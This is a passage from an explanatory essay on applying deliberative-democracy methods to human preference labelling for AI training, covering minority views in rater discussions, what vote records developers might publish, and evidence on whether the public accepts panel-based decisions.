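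Taken literally, this would count against any discussion that changes minds, but Xu and colleagues don't want to preserve mistakes such as misread instructions. The harder case is a rater who changes their mind about values after hearing an argument. If they still hold the new view when asked alone a week later, the discussion doesn't seem to have erased anything, since the new view is theirs too. If they go back to their old view, the discussion probably suppressed it.

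How the developer forms groups may affect whether a minority speaks up. O'Flynn and Sood warn that random assignment can leave minority members without enough company to voice their concerns. Suppose 20 percent of raters hold a minority view and the developer randomly forms groups of five. About 41 percent of groups would contain exactly one of them, 33 percent none, and 26 percent two or more. The developer could place minority members in pairs, but then more groups would have no one who holds that view.

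Discussion can also bring out differences that don't show up in votes. Two raters may both reject an answer about alcohol, one because it lectures the user and the other because it doesn't warn the user strongly enough. Their independent labels would match, but their explanations would show that they want opposite changes. A developer who kept only the votes would satisfy at most one of them.

### One label or the whole record

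How much of a minority view survives depends partly on what the developer publishes. Suppose 20 raters compare answers A and B, and A leads by 11 to 9 before a discussion and by 13 to 7 after it.

| Published record | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| One consensus label | A won |
| Totals before and after | A's narrow lead grew by two votes on each side |
| Each rater's two votes | Six people moved to A and four moved to B |
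| Votes and written reasons | Why seven people still prefer B |

The consensus label is the same for a 13–7 split as for a unanimous vote, so neither outsiders nor a reward model can distinguish them. The totals show the split but hide the fact that half the raters changed their minds during the discussion. Only the raters' reasons would show, for example, that all seven dissenters thought A was useless to someone who can't afford a doctor. The developer could then write a better answer instead of choosing between two flawed ones.

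Some of this is already practical. Xu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2 first released only average scores and later added each annotator's scores. They suggest that developers who must settle on one answer follow the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling but record dissenting opinions for later judges to use. They also cite an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them. Without that information, readers can't tell whose disagreement is preserved, even in a full record of votes.

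A fuller record has its own risks. In Deliberative Polls, the first survey is often by telephone and the last on paper, and O'Flynn and Sood warn that this change of format can create apparent shifts of opinion. Raters should therefore use the same interface for both votes. On a small panel, a written reason may also reveal who wrote it, and people with unpopular views may hide them if they expect to be identified. The developer could instead publish summaries of the reasons and let dissenters check that their arguments are included.

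### Will people accept the results?

Most of the evidence on acceptance concerns politics. In a survey experiment, *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) found that people saw a decision as fairer, and were more willing to accept one they disliked, when a mini-public had been involved. This was mostly true only when the authorities followed the mini-public's advice. *Mini-Publics, Lack of Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* cites another study in which ignoring the advice left people with a worse view of the process than if there had been no mini-public. A company that advertises a public panel and then overrides it could therefore lose trust.

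People also care who takes part. Lafont discusses a study by Pow, van Dijk and Marien in which respondents were more likely to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as being like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked the decision. Respondents wanted the assembly to include enough people who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, but also people from the opposing camp. This suggests that matching a panel to the census may not be enough. Disabled users, for example, would probably want disabled raters to be among those judging answers about disability benefits.

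The closest evidence from technology is less favourable to panels of ordinary people. In 2022, Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users content moderation decisions attributed variously to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the juries or the algorithms. Whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it, so even a good procedure may not win over people who dislike its results.

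AI moderation could make deliberation harder to accept. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described deliberation in which either AI or humans handled tasks such as moderating. People were less willing to join the AI version and expected its quality to be lower. However, they were responding only to a description. Participants who used the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, preferred its statements to those of human mediators, so people may distrust the idea of an AI mediator but still like what it writes.

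Lafont warns that surveys like these can't settle whether a procedure *deserves* acceptance. People might trust an expert panel that ignores them, or reject a fair discussion because their side lost. Nobody seems to have asked users what they think of a chatbot trained on deliberated judgements. A useful experiment would show people the same answers, including some they disagree with, alongside different accounts of how raters had chosen them. It could also test whether seeing the dissenters' reasons makes people on the losing side more willing to accept the result.
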